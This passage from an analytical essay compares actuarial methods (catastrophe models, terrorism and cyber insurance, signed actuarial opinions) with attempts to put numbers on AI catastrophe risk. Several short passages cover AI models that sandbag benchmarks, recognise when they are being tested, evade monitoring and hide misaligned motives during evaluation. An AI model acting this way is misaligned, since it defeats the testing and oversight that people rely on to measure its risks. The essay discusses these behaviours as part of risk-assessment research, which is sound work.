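Four years without an event, about as long as ChatGPT has been available, are consistent with an event rate that would alarm any regulator. Showing from the record alone that the annual rate is below 1 in 200 would take about 600 such years. The true rate may be far below the upper bound, but evidence for that has to come from outside the record.

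Pooling data can shorten the wait. A hundred factories that each run for six years without an explosion provide 600 factory-years of data, which puts an upper bound of 1 in 200 on each factory's annual risk of an explosion. This works only if the factories are similar, their risks are independent, and the rate of explosions stays constant. A constant rate is a strong assumption for anything that changes quickly.

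### Replacing missing claims with simulated disasters

Hurricane Andrew cost insurers roughly $15 billion and led many American actuaries to adopt computer simulations. Insurers' claims records had been a poor guide, because a few decades of claims include few major hurricanes and reflect the houses and prices of the time. If developers have since built on a stretch of coast that used to be empty, the old claims there will be close to zero however dangerous the place is.

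Catastrophe models get around this by simulating the storms and applying them to today's buildings. Saleh, in *Catastrophe modeling for a resilient future*, describes the five components. He works for Moody's, which sells such models. A single invented house, worth $300,000, shows how they fit together:

1. **Event set.** The model holds a library of simulated and historical storms. Suppose only two of them affect this house, a strong one with a yearly rate of 0.01 and a weaker one with a rate of 0.04.
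2. **Hazard.** For each storm, the model calculates the wind speed at the house.
3. **Vulnerability.** A damage curve converts wind speed into damage, here 20% of the value in the strong storm and 3% in the weaker one.
4. **Exposure.** The insurer's records supply the value of the house and its type of construction. The damage comes to $60,000 or $9,000.
5. **Financial module.** The owner pays the first $6,000, so the insurer pays $54,000 or $3,000.

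The average yearly loss is 0.01 × $54,000 + 0.04 × $3,000 = $660. A real model repeats this for thousands of storms and every insured building, then adds up the losses from each storm. From these totals, the insurer can also estimate the loss it should expect to exceed only once in, say, 100 years.

This is still the compound Poisson approach, but the frequency now comes from the event set and the cost from the other components. Modellers can use physics to calculate how wind weakens as a storm moves inland, and engineers can measure what a given wind does to a roof. Modellers have to use judgement to decide whether the storms of the past century are a fair guide to next year's, or how much builders will charge when a whole city needs new roofs at once. These judgements can change the estimate a great deal. If the strong storm destroys 30% of the house's value instead of 20%, the average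 yearly loss rises from $660 to $960.

### How Florida reviews hurricane models

Insurers want to use these models to justify their prices, so they have a reason to prefer models that predict high losses. In 1995 the Florida legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to decide which models are acceptable, partly "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals". Its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) describes how the commission works.

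The Commission revises its standards every two years and sorts them into six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computing. One standard requires a model to reproduce known hurricane losses. Experts in each discipline certify their own parts of the model, so the actuary does not have to vouch for the meteorology.

A company submits its model by 1 November. The Commission lists any missing documentation and any questions about the model's theoretical soundness, then sends a team of specialists to inspect the model on site. According to the Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025), the team spent 3 to 6 March 2025 reviewing Moody's hurricane model. The company next presents its model to the Commission, partly in a closed session that protects trade secrets. The members then vote in public, one by one, on each group of standards. The Commission does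 not accept a model that fails a single standard, although the company can appeal.

Six organisations have had models accepted under the 2023 standards. An insurer may not modify an accepted model that it uses in a rate filing, so executives who dislike the result can't adjust the model to get a different one. They may still be able to switch to another accepted model whose result they prefer.

The arrangement depends on the state filling the Commission's seats. In November 2025, five of the twelve seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer design. Florida's Chief Financial Officer makes the appointments to all five. The inspection team included people with those skills, but they don't vote.

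Even a full Commission couldn't confirm the most extreme results, because a century of records contains, on average, only one loss of the size a model predicts once in 100 years. The Commission can check the model's components and its results for ordinary storms, which gives some reason to trust the extremes because the same physics governs both. This argument is much weaker for hazards that don't follow physical laws.

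### Terrorism: an opponent who adapts

A terrorist might respond to better security by choosing another target, but a hurricane doesn't change course because a town has strengthened its roofs. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a group attacks one of two buildings, that it is equally likely to choose either, and that an attack costs $1 billion. The average yearly loss is $20 million. If guards make the first building impossible to attack, a model built like a hurricane model would treat the second building's risk as unchanged and estimate an average yearly loss of $10 million. But if the group would attack the second building instead, the average yearly loss is still $20 million.

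Under a 2002 law passed after the September 11 attacks, the American government has promised to share insurers' losses from terrorism. In 2025 it would have paid 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, once the industry's total passed $200 million. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that insurers have had too few terrorism losses to rely on claims data, and that modelling is one alternative. Each year the Treasury therefore invents a new attack (Federal Register, 2026) and requires insurers to report what it would cost them.

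The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists hijack a cargo jet and blow it up 70 metres above a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, with the force of 10 tons of TNT. Property within 100 metres is a total loss. Damage is 50% between 100 and 300 metres, and 25% between 300 and 500 metres. Forty per cent of the insured workers in the zone die. At the same moment, malware disables a large cloud provider. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours and the rest in stages over a week, for an average outage of about three days.

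Insurers' answers imply a total loss of about $14.6 billion, including about $12.9 billion from the cyber losses. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, came to about $1.5 billion. Both totals leave out small insurers, which don't have to answer, and liability claims, which the Treasury considers too hard to project.

The exercise shows the government which insurers would be in trouble and how much the public might have to pay. The Treasury supplies the event and the physical damage, and insurers work out the cost from their own policies. The Treasury doesn't ask how likely the attack is, so insurers estimate one value of X in the formula and don't estimate λ.

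Insurers charge for terrorism cover, so somebody has to judge, at least implicitly, how often attacks will happen. The Federal Insurance Office reports that prices for workers' compensation, which covers injured employees, are based partly on terrorism models. When insurers charged for the terrorism part of that cover in 2025, it made up 19% of the premium in Washington, D.C., and 0.3% in Vermont. The ranking is plausible because the capital is a more likely target than a rural state. The absolute level is much harder to defend, and the government's support means that insurers don't have to estimate the most extreme losses accurately. One modelling firm's loss estimates for nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks run as high as $625 billion, but the federal programme caps the combined losses of insurers and the government at $100 billion a year.

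Carpenter and colleagues propose extending the Treasury's exercise to frontier AI. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probabilities and costs. Separating the teams seems sensible, because people who spend weeks writing a vivid scenario may come to think it likely. The process could reveal dangers that nobody had considered. But the underwriters would still have to estimate how often such catastrophes happen, which the Treasury's exercise leaves out, and they would have no more past events to learn from than terrorism insurers do.

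### Cyber: many policies, one event

Cyber insurers receive plenty of claims, so they can estimate the frequency of ordinary attacks reasonably well. But many of their customers depend on the same software, so their losses can be linked. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independence between losses among the conditions that make a risk insurable. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who says insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that hits many customers at once.

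Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will average 100 a year and almost always get between 70 and 130. If the claims instead all come from the failure of one shared cloud provider, which has a 1% chance of failing in any year, the average is still 100, but the insurer gets no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the remaining year.

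This undermines the pooling that worked for the factories. Five years without a loss across 10,000 customers provide only five years of evidence about a failure of the shared provider, not 50,000, so the rate of such failures could plausibly be as high as 0.6 a year.

Engineers can help estimate the cost of an attack by finding out which companies rely on which provider and how long recovery would take. The frequency of attacks depends on what attackers want and on flaws that nobody has found yet, and no physical law limits either. Past attacks are also a poor guide when software and defences change every year.

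Insurers may not notice that they are covering a risk. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, they worried about cyber losses under policies that didn't mention cyber risk. Leung and colleagues report that the Lloyd's market responded by requiring property policies to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly. A model of only an insurer's cyber policies would have missed losses under its other policies, however accurately it estimated the attack rate.

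### Long-term care: a slow failure

Actuaries have also made very expensive mistakes without a sudden disaster. Long-term care insurance pays for a nursing home or help at home, often decades after the customer buys it. When American insurers began selling it widely, they had little history to learn from. Their actuaries had to predict how many customers would keep their policies, how long those customers would live, how much care they would need, and what the insurers would earn on their investments in the meantime.

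Far more customers kept their policies than the actuaries had expected. This costs the insurer money, because a customer who cancels early has paid premiums and will never claim. Small differences in the yearly cancellation rate have a large effect over time. If 5% of customers cancel each year, 36 out of every 100 remain after 20 years, compared with 82 if only 1% cancel.

Interest rates also fell. An insurer that earns 6% a year needs to set aside $31 today to pay $100 in 20 years, but one that earns 3% needs $55. Combining the two errors makes the cost about four times what the actuary planned for. (The percentages are illustrative, but both errors did happen, and in the same direction.)

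In January 2018, General Electric announced an after-tax charge of $6.2 billion on its old insurance policies, more than a decade after it had stopped taking on new long-term care business. It expected to add about $15 billion to its reserves over seven years. Higher claims from elderly customers were a large part of the problem, along with cancellations and interest rates.

Selling more policies would not have protected these insurers, because having more customers evens out chance differences between them but does not correct an assumption that is wrong for all of them. The credibility formula would not have protected them either. It gives the most weight to outside information when the insurer's own data are thin, and here that information came largely from other kinds of insurance, whose customers behaved differently.

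The assumption about cancellations was at least easy to check early. An insurer with 10,000 policies that expects 5% of customers to cancel each year should see about 500 cancellations a year. If only 100 customers cancel, the gap is too large to be chance, and the actuary can correct the estimate long before most of the claims arrive.

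## Whether AI catastrophe risk can be estimated to that standard

Insurers could have caught their long-term care error early by counting cancellations. Researchers who model AI risk also need events they can count early, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. The most detailed models so far give figures for ordinary cybercrime that an actuary could probably defend as documented judgement. Catastrophes are much harder to estimate, and nobody has a validated model of how humans might lose control of an AI system.

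### A six-step method for cyber misuse

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method developed at SaferAI, a research organisation. Jackson and colleagues include it among the few publications that give the field a methodological foundation. It has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Modellers combine types of attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations in the paper's example, and keep a plausible and representative few.
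2. **Break each scenario into parameters.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** Crime statistics, case studies and expert review give the expected loss if attackers had no useful AI.
4. **Choose indicators.** These are mostly benchmark scores, because real incidents involving AI are too scarce.
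5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts judge how each parameter would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A simulation turns them into a range for the yearly loss.

This is the same frequency-and-cost approach that actuaries use for storms. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a state. Their baseline for one type of ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies is:

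10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

They checked this against outside data. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the members of these ten groups, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The check is rough and leaves out recovery costs, which are larger than ransoms, but actuarial standards call for this kind of reconciliation.

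To estimate the uplift, experts consider benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve and estimate the parameter on that assumption. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.

The researchers turn each expert's answer into a probability curve. Suppose an expert's best guess for one step is 65%, and the expert is 90% sure that the true value lies between 50% and 80%. A Beta distribution with parameters 18 and 10 fits this fairly well. Its height at p is proportional to p¹⁷ × (1 − p)⁹, so it peaks at 17/26, or about 65%. A Beta distribution can be skewed in either direction and only covers values from 0% to 100%. For money and counts, they use a related curve whose mean is (lowest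 + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If recovering from an attack costs between $0.3 million and $1.5 million, and most likely $0.65 million, the mean is $0.73 million.

A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value from each curve, calculates the average yearly loss and repeats this many times. The spread of results shows how unsure the experts are about that average. It doesn't show how much the loss would vary from year to year, which an insurer needs to know to decide how much capital to hold.

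### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part in the study, and nine agreed. Those nine estimated the uplift for only one scenario, the ransomware attacks above, which required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers from the model.

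The researchers compared the baseline with AI that matched the best benchmark results available in October 2025, and with AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. At the 2025 level, the estimated loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher again when AI could solve every task. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently gained more from AI.

The estimate fell in two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the high values that had raised the average. So part of the apparent fall in risk came from how an AI model expresses uncertainty. Murray and colleagues disclose this, as a professional standard would require, but an assessor would have to correct for it before signing.

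In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies the parameters, so these gaps compound, and the two estimates of the increase in total loss could differ by more than a factor of ten.

The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. An assessor signing for a particular developer would have to estimate how well that developer's safeguards work, which the study leaves out. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism.

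### Why dependence between steps matters

Suppose an attack needs five steps, and each has a 30% chance of success on average. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.0024, or about 1 in 400.

Now suppose nobody knows how much an AI model helps attackers. If it is nearly useless, every step has a 10% chance. If it is very good, every step has a 50% chance. When both possibilities are equally likely, the average for each step is still 30%, but the probability that the whole attack succeeds is:

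½ × 0.1⁵ + ½ × 0.5⁵ = 0.0156

That is 1 in 64, more than six times higher. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the AI model is very good, which is obscured when each step is averaged separately, as in the independent calculation. If a regulator had set a limit of 1%, whether the attack exceeded it would depend on which calculation was used.

The cyber study deals with part of this problem. Its experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and its simulation takes all the values in a run from the same expert. If one expert answered 10% for every step and another answered 50%, this method would correctly give 0.0156, whereas picking an expert at random for each step would give 0.0024. But the simulation still draws each step separately within one expert's answers, so it would also give 0.0024 for a single expert who was unsure whether the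 chance was 10% at every step or 50% at every step.

The study also leaves out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues expect more people to try when success is more likely. Suppose there is an equal chance of 10 attackers with a 5% success rate or 30 attackers with a 15% success rate, and each attacker tries once. Multiplying the average number of attackers (20) by the average success rate (10%) gives 2 expected successes. The correct figure is 2.5, the average of 0.5 successes in the first case and 4.5 in the second.

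*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes handling such links with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities influence others, and each quantity's probability depends on the ones pointing to it. In the five-step example, one quantity, how good the AI model is, would point to all five steps. If the first step succeeded in a realistic trial, the chance that the AI model is very good would rise from 50% to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.05), or 83%, and the chance of completing the next step would rise from 30% to 43%.

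The proposal is a research plan to help regulators and developers set and apply risk thresholds, meaning levels of risk that they will not accept or that trigger extra precautions. Early networks would probably be small or medium-sized and be used to answer narrow questions about a few critical thresholds. The cyber study already represents its scenarios as simplified Bayesian networks.

A network makes assumptions about dependence visible, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities. If the chance that the AI model is very good were 10% instead of 50%, the probability of a successful attack would drop to about 0.3%, well under the 1% limit. An assessor would have to justify that estimate more carefully than the estimate for any individual step.

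### From ordinary losses to catastrophes

SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to the damage from a single incident, not to a yearly total. The ransomware losses in the baseline could grow tenfold and pass $1 billion a year without any attack costing more than a few million dollars.

To estimate the chance of a single very large loss, an assessor needs to know how quickly attacks become rarer as they become more expensive. Actuaries often use a Pareto distribution for this. If the smallest loss is m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m ÷ x)^α, where a lower α (alpha) means more very large losses. Suppose 128 attacks succeed each year against a wide range of targets, and each costs at least $1 million. (The figures are invented.)

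| α | Chance that one attack exceeds $1 billion | Expected number of such attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 in 5,600 | One every 44 years |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | One every 250 years |
| 1.75 | 1 in 178,000 | One every 1,400 years |

If the true value were 1.5, a year of data on 128 attacks would typically leave an uncertainty of about ±0.25, so all three rows would be plausible. More data would narrow the range, but only if the same curve continues up to losses a thousand times larger than the smallest.

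The six-step method asks experts about average damage rather than extreme losses. Murray and colleagues warn that it probably underestimates total risk if damage has a long tail, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately. Until someone does, the method's results are more relevant to how much AI adds to ordinary crime than to what SB 53 requires of developers.

### Events that nobody has imagined

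The cyber models also leave out attacks that follow none of their listed paths. A modeller can allow for these with a "leak" term, the probability that harm occurs in some way the model doesn't describe. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. For a rare catastrophe, that choice could matter more than everything else in the model. If the listed paths add up to a 0.1% chance and the true leak is 0.5%, setting it to zero omits more than four-fifths of the risk.

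Carpenter and colleagues, who proposed pairing scenario writers with underwriters, try to reduce this gap. They divide possible catastrophes into three classes: events people have observed, events people have imagined but not observed, and events nobody has yet imagined. Their model assumes that people record every scenario and forget nothing, so an event can move from unimagined to imagined, and from imagined to observed, but never back. Waiting would eventually reveal every event that can happen, but people would have to suffer each one, so writing scenarios is meant to help them learn faster.

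While the underwriters assess each scenario, they also update their estimates of events that have already happened. The agency that writes the scenarios combines these assessments and updated estimates, publishes the result and starts on the next scenario. Carpenter and colleagues call the result a process-knowable risk estimate and compare it with a naive estimate based only on observed events.

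The underlying mathematics represents each category of risk as a combination of a steady trend, small random fluctuations and occasional large jumps, which are the catastrophes. The average yearly loss from the jumps is their yearly frequency times their average size, as it is for storms. Analysts can study each category separately and then add the averages.

As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose observed incidents cost an average of $10 million a year, which is the naive estimate. The writers then imagine a $5 billion failure, and the underwriters estimate that it would happen once in 250 years. That adds $20 million a year, raising the estimate to $30 million. Any event the writers haven't imagined still adds nothing to the estimate.

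Several things could go wrong with that sum. If two teams describe nearly the same attack, adding their scenarios counts the risk twice. A scenario that specifies the street and the hour has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so the underwriters need to know what wider class of events it stands for. The model also requires the average jump to be finite, which rules out the longest-tailed loss distributions. (A Pareto distribution with an α of 1 or less has no finite average.)

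An assessor can't count the events nobody has imagined, but could check how often real incidents match a scenario already on file. If half of this year's serious incidents matched none of those scenarios, the risk estimate would probably be missing a lot. The check would work much better for small incidents than for catastrophes, because small incidents happen often enough to count.

### Checking estimates when the catastrophe hasn't happened

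The lack of data is the most serious obstacle to meeting professional standards. Murray and colleagues make a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the rate of attacks. But a few years without an attack give only a loose limit, and AI models were less capable during those years.

Researchers have tried several substitutes. In one test, they secretly changed three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasoning behind them, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three altered figures. This shows that a competent reviewer can catch bad baseline figures, although the test involved only one reviewer and didn't cover estimates of AI uplift.

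They have also compared estimates from independent groups, but acknowledge that two groups can agree and both be wrong. They would prefer to publish predictions before someone runs a controlled trial of how much AI helps people with cyber tasks, so that everyone could see if a prediction was wrong.

Crime data could provide another check. One of the models predicts that each ransomware group will launch substantially more attacks once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, one of the two benchmarks. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. This check comes closest to counting cancellations, because it tests an important assumption with data that arrive early. But AI models, defences and criminals' habits all change at the same time, so a rise in attacks might have another cause.

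These checks could make estimates of ordinary cyber losses reasonably sound within a few years. They would help less with estimates of extreme losses, because a model can correctly predict the number of attacks and still be badly wrong about how many cause losses above $1 billion.

### When experts disagree

Expert elicitation has a long history in nuclear safety, where regulators rely on it. It works best when experts know the limits of their knowledge. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues tested whether experts whose guesses were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some outliers were about as confident as everyone else. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline supplied in the question, apparently because they overlooked it.

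For catastrophic AI risk as a whole, surveyed experts give much higher probabilities than most regulators would accept for any other technology. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 10% or more within five years if current trends continue. Even with practical precautions, they put the chance above 5% for all 24.

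These numbers are hard to interpret together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If either all of them happened or none did, it would be 10%. The experts may not have meant either figure, since people often answer questions one at a time without checking what their answers imply together. An actuary presenting 18 such estimates to a board would have to explain how they combine.

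These forecasts at least have a five-year deadline. Eighteen risks of 10% each imply an average of 1.8 catastrophes in that time, whether or not the risks are linked. Having none would count strongly against independent risks of that size, because the chance of that would be 15%, but only weakly against fully linked risks, where the chance would be 90%.

Estimates of human extinction vary even more and usually have no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a 2023 survey of AI researchers with answers from the audience at a Harvard University event. Asked how likely future AI advances are to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard audience's median was around 50%, but the audience chose to attend an event on the subject, so its answers are a poor guide to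 expert opinion. Even among the researchers, the mean is about three times the median, and the data don't settle which is the better single estimate.

### AI systems that behave differently under test

All the cyber risk models treat benchmark scores as accurate measures of what an AI model can do. The scores could be too low because the testers didn't try hard enough, or because the AI model strategically underperformed (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues describe this as a common cause that would lower the estimates in every risk model at once. They expect its probability to have more influence than any other parameter in a fuller model.

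A small chance that tests missed a dangerous ability can dominate a risk estimate. In an invented example, tests imply a catastrophe risk of 0.1% a year, but there is a 10% chance that they missed an ability that makes the risk 5%. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, nearly six times the figure from the tests alone. Only better testing, not more scenarios or cyber experts, would reduce the 10%.

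Insurers face a similar problem when customers lie on application forms, but they eventually learn from claims how common such lies are. An AI risk assessor could estimate how often ordinary testing misses abilities by having a second team test the same model with more time and better tools. This would reveal weak testing, but it would be less reliable with a model that can recognise that it is being tested both times.

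### Misuse and loss of control

Criminals use AI to commit more of the crimes that already happen, so a modeller can start from known rates of ransomware or fraud and estimate how much AI adds. There is less data on biological weapons, but researchers can still make conditional estimates. Murray and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's estimate of how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if more science students were able to make a pathogen.

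Even for misuse, the baseline can be zero. If AI let amateurs attack a kind of facility they had never been able to attack before, multiplying the old number of attacks by any uplift would still give zero. The modeller would have to estimate the number of attackers directly, with no past record to start from.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human authority and people can't stop it, always has this problem. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, calls such scenarios unprecedented by definition and says early estimates will probably rely heavily on experts. Murray and colleagues believe their six steps could also apply to loss of control, because such a scenario still has an actor, a sequence of events and measurable harm. But they have tested the method in depth only on cyber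 misuse, and they accept that the step for estimating a baseline would have to change.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more cautious. It examines the evidence for properties that loss of control would require, but does not combine them into a single estimate because no validated model shows how they fit together. It describes loss of control as "weakly plausible" on the current evidence. This verbal judgement is probably closer than a percentage to what an actuary could sign.

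Knowing what loss of control requires could still be useful. If it requires a certain ability, its probability can't be higher than the probability that the AI model has that ability. An assessor who could show that the model almost certainly lacks the ability could therefore set an upper limit on the risk without modelling anything else. This argument gets weaker as AI models improve, and it fails if they can hide their abilities.

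*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) does produce a number. It scores an AI model on misaligned motives (M), capabilities that enable harm (C) and ability to evade monitoring (E), then multiplies the three:

LoC = M × C × E

Multiplying reflects the idea that all three must be present. With M = 0.2, C = 0.9 and E = 0.5, the result is 0.09. The inputs are average scores on test tasks, and nobody has linked them to how often anything happens in the world, so the result doesn't mean a 9% chance of losing control. The score could help rank AI models or show that one is more worrying than its predecessor.

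The formula can also understate risk, especially for the most dangerous systems, because an AI model that is good at evading monitoring might hide its motives during the test. Suppose its true scores are M = 0.6, C = 0.8 and E = 0.8, which give 0.38. If it hides its motives well enough to score 0.1 on M, the result falls to 0.06.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

In the sceptical essay mentioned earlier, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can base a probability on past frequencies, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroid strikes. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI and no theory precise enough to yield a number, so forecasters have to rely on judgement.

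Forecasters usually prove their judgement is good with a track record, but nobody can build one on extinction, and skill at everyday forecasts may not carry over. After decades in which nothing happens, a forecaster who says 1% and one who says 0.01% will have almost identical scores. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such probabilities and should prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

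One reply is that governments have to decide anyway, and allowing a company to release an AI model implies that the risk is acceptable. This shows that the decision involves a judgement about risk, but not that the available numbers are reliable. Murray and colleagues offer a better reply, which is that a number can be shown to be wrong, unlike a word such as "significantly", so people who publish numbers can learn from their errors. But they need outcomes to check the numbers against, and those are available for ransomware but not for extinction.

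Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem right about extinction, and their argument applies nearly as well to loss of control. It is weaker against misuse at the level SB 53 covers, because past frequencies exist for many of the components and an assessor can test some of the assumptions within a year or two. The argument regains much of its strength for the most extreme losses, where the estimate depends on how far a curve fitted to ordinary losses extends.

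### Risk ratings in words

Developers still state some of their most important risk judgements in words. In its system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, Anthropic rated misalignment risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in 2026 and then "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. The change could mean the company thinks the danger has grown, or that it has become less sure of the evidence. Without a definition of each word, a regulator can't tell whether the estimate has doubled or grown a hundredfold, or compare it with another company's "low".

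Murray and colleagues describe a compromise proposed by Wisakanto and others, which assigns each level of likelihood a range of probabilities. For example, "very low" might mean less than 1 in 10,000 a year, and "low" between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. An assessor could then give a rough probability without implying more precision than the evidence supports.

Defined bands would also make it clear when an estimate is too vague to use. The invented estimate given earlier for cyberattacks causing over $1 billion of damage ran from 0.04% to about 15% a year. If each band covered a factor of ten, that range would overlap four of them. An assessor who reported only one would hide most of the uncertainty.

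## The actuarial opinion and the financial audit compared

An AI risk assessor whose estimate ranges from 0.04% to 15% would have to decide what opinion, if any, to sign. Actuaries have a standard set of opinions for such cases, including a formal way to decline to give one. Auditors also have standard opinions, but theirs are about whether a company's financial statements follow accounting rules. Regulators of frontier AI developers need both kinds of opinion, but recent audit proposals mostly provide the kind auditors give.

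### What an auditor signs

A financial audit starts with a statement by the company's managers, usually the annual accounts. Suppose the builders' insurer states that it paid £2 million in claims this year and owns £10 million of assets. Accounting standards define what counts as a paid claim or an asset, and how to measure each. The auditor gathers evidence, for example by asking the bank to confirm a balance, matching a sample of payments to claim files, and testing whether the insurer's controls catch mistakes.

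The auditor looks only for material errors, which are those that could change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. If the auditor sets the threshold for materiality at £200,000, a £500 error matters only if there are hundreds like it. The auditor offers only "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence, short of certainty, that no material error remains.

Auditors give their opinions in mostly standard wording. In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are fair in all material respects. Otherwise the auditor can qualify the opinion (the accounts are fair except for a particular item), give an adverse opinion (the accounts as a whole are misleading) or disclaim an opinion (there was too little evidence to decide). The standard wording makes an unfavorable opinion easy to spot, but a company that barely passed gets much the same wording as one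 that passed easily.

### What an actuary signs

American property and liability insurers file a Statement of Actuarial Opinion with their annual accounts. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, sets out what the opinion must contain. Under its draft 2026 instructions, *Actuarial Opinion*, the actuary gives an opinion on whether the reserves meet state law, follow accepted actuarial standards and "make a reasonable provision" for unpaid claims.

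The actuary must choose one of five types of opinion, which the Actuarial Standards Board's *Statements of Actuarial Opinion Regarding Property/Casualty Loss* (2024) also defines. Suppose the builders' insurer had to file one, and its actuary considered any reserve from £7 million to £9.5 million reasonable. (The range is invented.)

- **Reasonable:** the insurer's reserve is within that range.
- **Inadequate:** the reserve is below £7 million. The actuary must disclose the £7 million minimum.
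- **Excessive:** the reserve is above £9.5 million. The actuary must disclose that maximum.
- **Qualified:** the actuary can't estimate one part, such as claims on tower blocks, but gives an opinion on the rest.
- **No opinion:** the data or analysis are too weak to support any conclusion. The actuary should explain why.

Managers could set the reserve at £7 million or £9.5 million and get the same "reasonable" opinion. The actuary must therefore also comment on the risk of material adverse deviation, which is the risk that claims exceed the reserve by enough to matter. The actuary states how large a shortfall would be material, explains that choice, and says whether there are significant risks that could cause one that large.

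NAIC's *Regulatory Guidance on Property and Casualty Statutory Statements of Actuarial Opinion* (2026), a draft from July, includes a simple test. The risk probably exists if the reserve plus the material amount is still within the range of reasonable estimates. If £1 million is material and the builders' insurer holds £8 million, the sum is £9 million, which is within the range, so the actuary should probably report the risk. If the insurer holds £9 million, the sum of £10 million is outside the range. The guidance describes the actuary's comments as the most valuable information in the statement.

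Under these rules, if an assessor considered any cyberattack estimate from 0.04% to 15% reasonable, a developer that published 0.05% would get the same verdict as one that published 10%, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from the verdict. A qualified opinion that covered only the predicted number of ordinary attacks would be more useful.

One feature of the actuarial opinion fits AI less well. The standard defines a loss as the cost of an event that has already taken place, so an actuary's December opinion on a property insurer's loss reserve covers last summer's hurricane but not next summer's. An AI risk assessor would have to sign an opinion on events that have not yet happened, which is harder. British chief actuaries come somewhat closer to doing this, because they also give an opinion on the risks their insurer accepts and the prices it charges.

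The other feature is the definition of an error. An actuary who finds that an opinion relied on incorrect data must tell the board within five business days if correct data would have materially changed the opinion. But under the NAIC's instructions, an opinion is not in error just because "actual results differ from those projected". This is fair to actuaries, since an event with a 1% chance will sometimes happen, but someone whose estimates are consistently poor may never make an error under this definition. Regulators partly deal with this by requiring an explanation when an insurer's past reserves prove unusually far off, but they could hardly do the same for a catastrophe that has never happened.

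### How auditors and actuaries already work together

An insurer's reserve appears in its accounts, so the auditor has to form a view on it, but few accountants have the skills to do so. Auditing standards let auditors use specialists. For reserves the specialist is normally an actuary, but the auditor remains responsible for the opinion on the accounts.

Britain made this arrangement more formal for life insurers when it introduced the Reviewing Actuary after Equitable Life's closure. Until April 2024, under the IFoA's *Practising Certificates* (2023), the Reviewing Actuary of a large life insurer needed the same certificate as the insurer's chief actuary, and so had to be eligible for the job they were reviewing.

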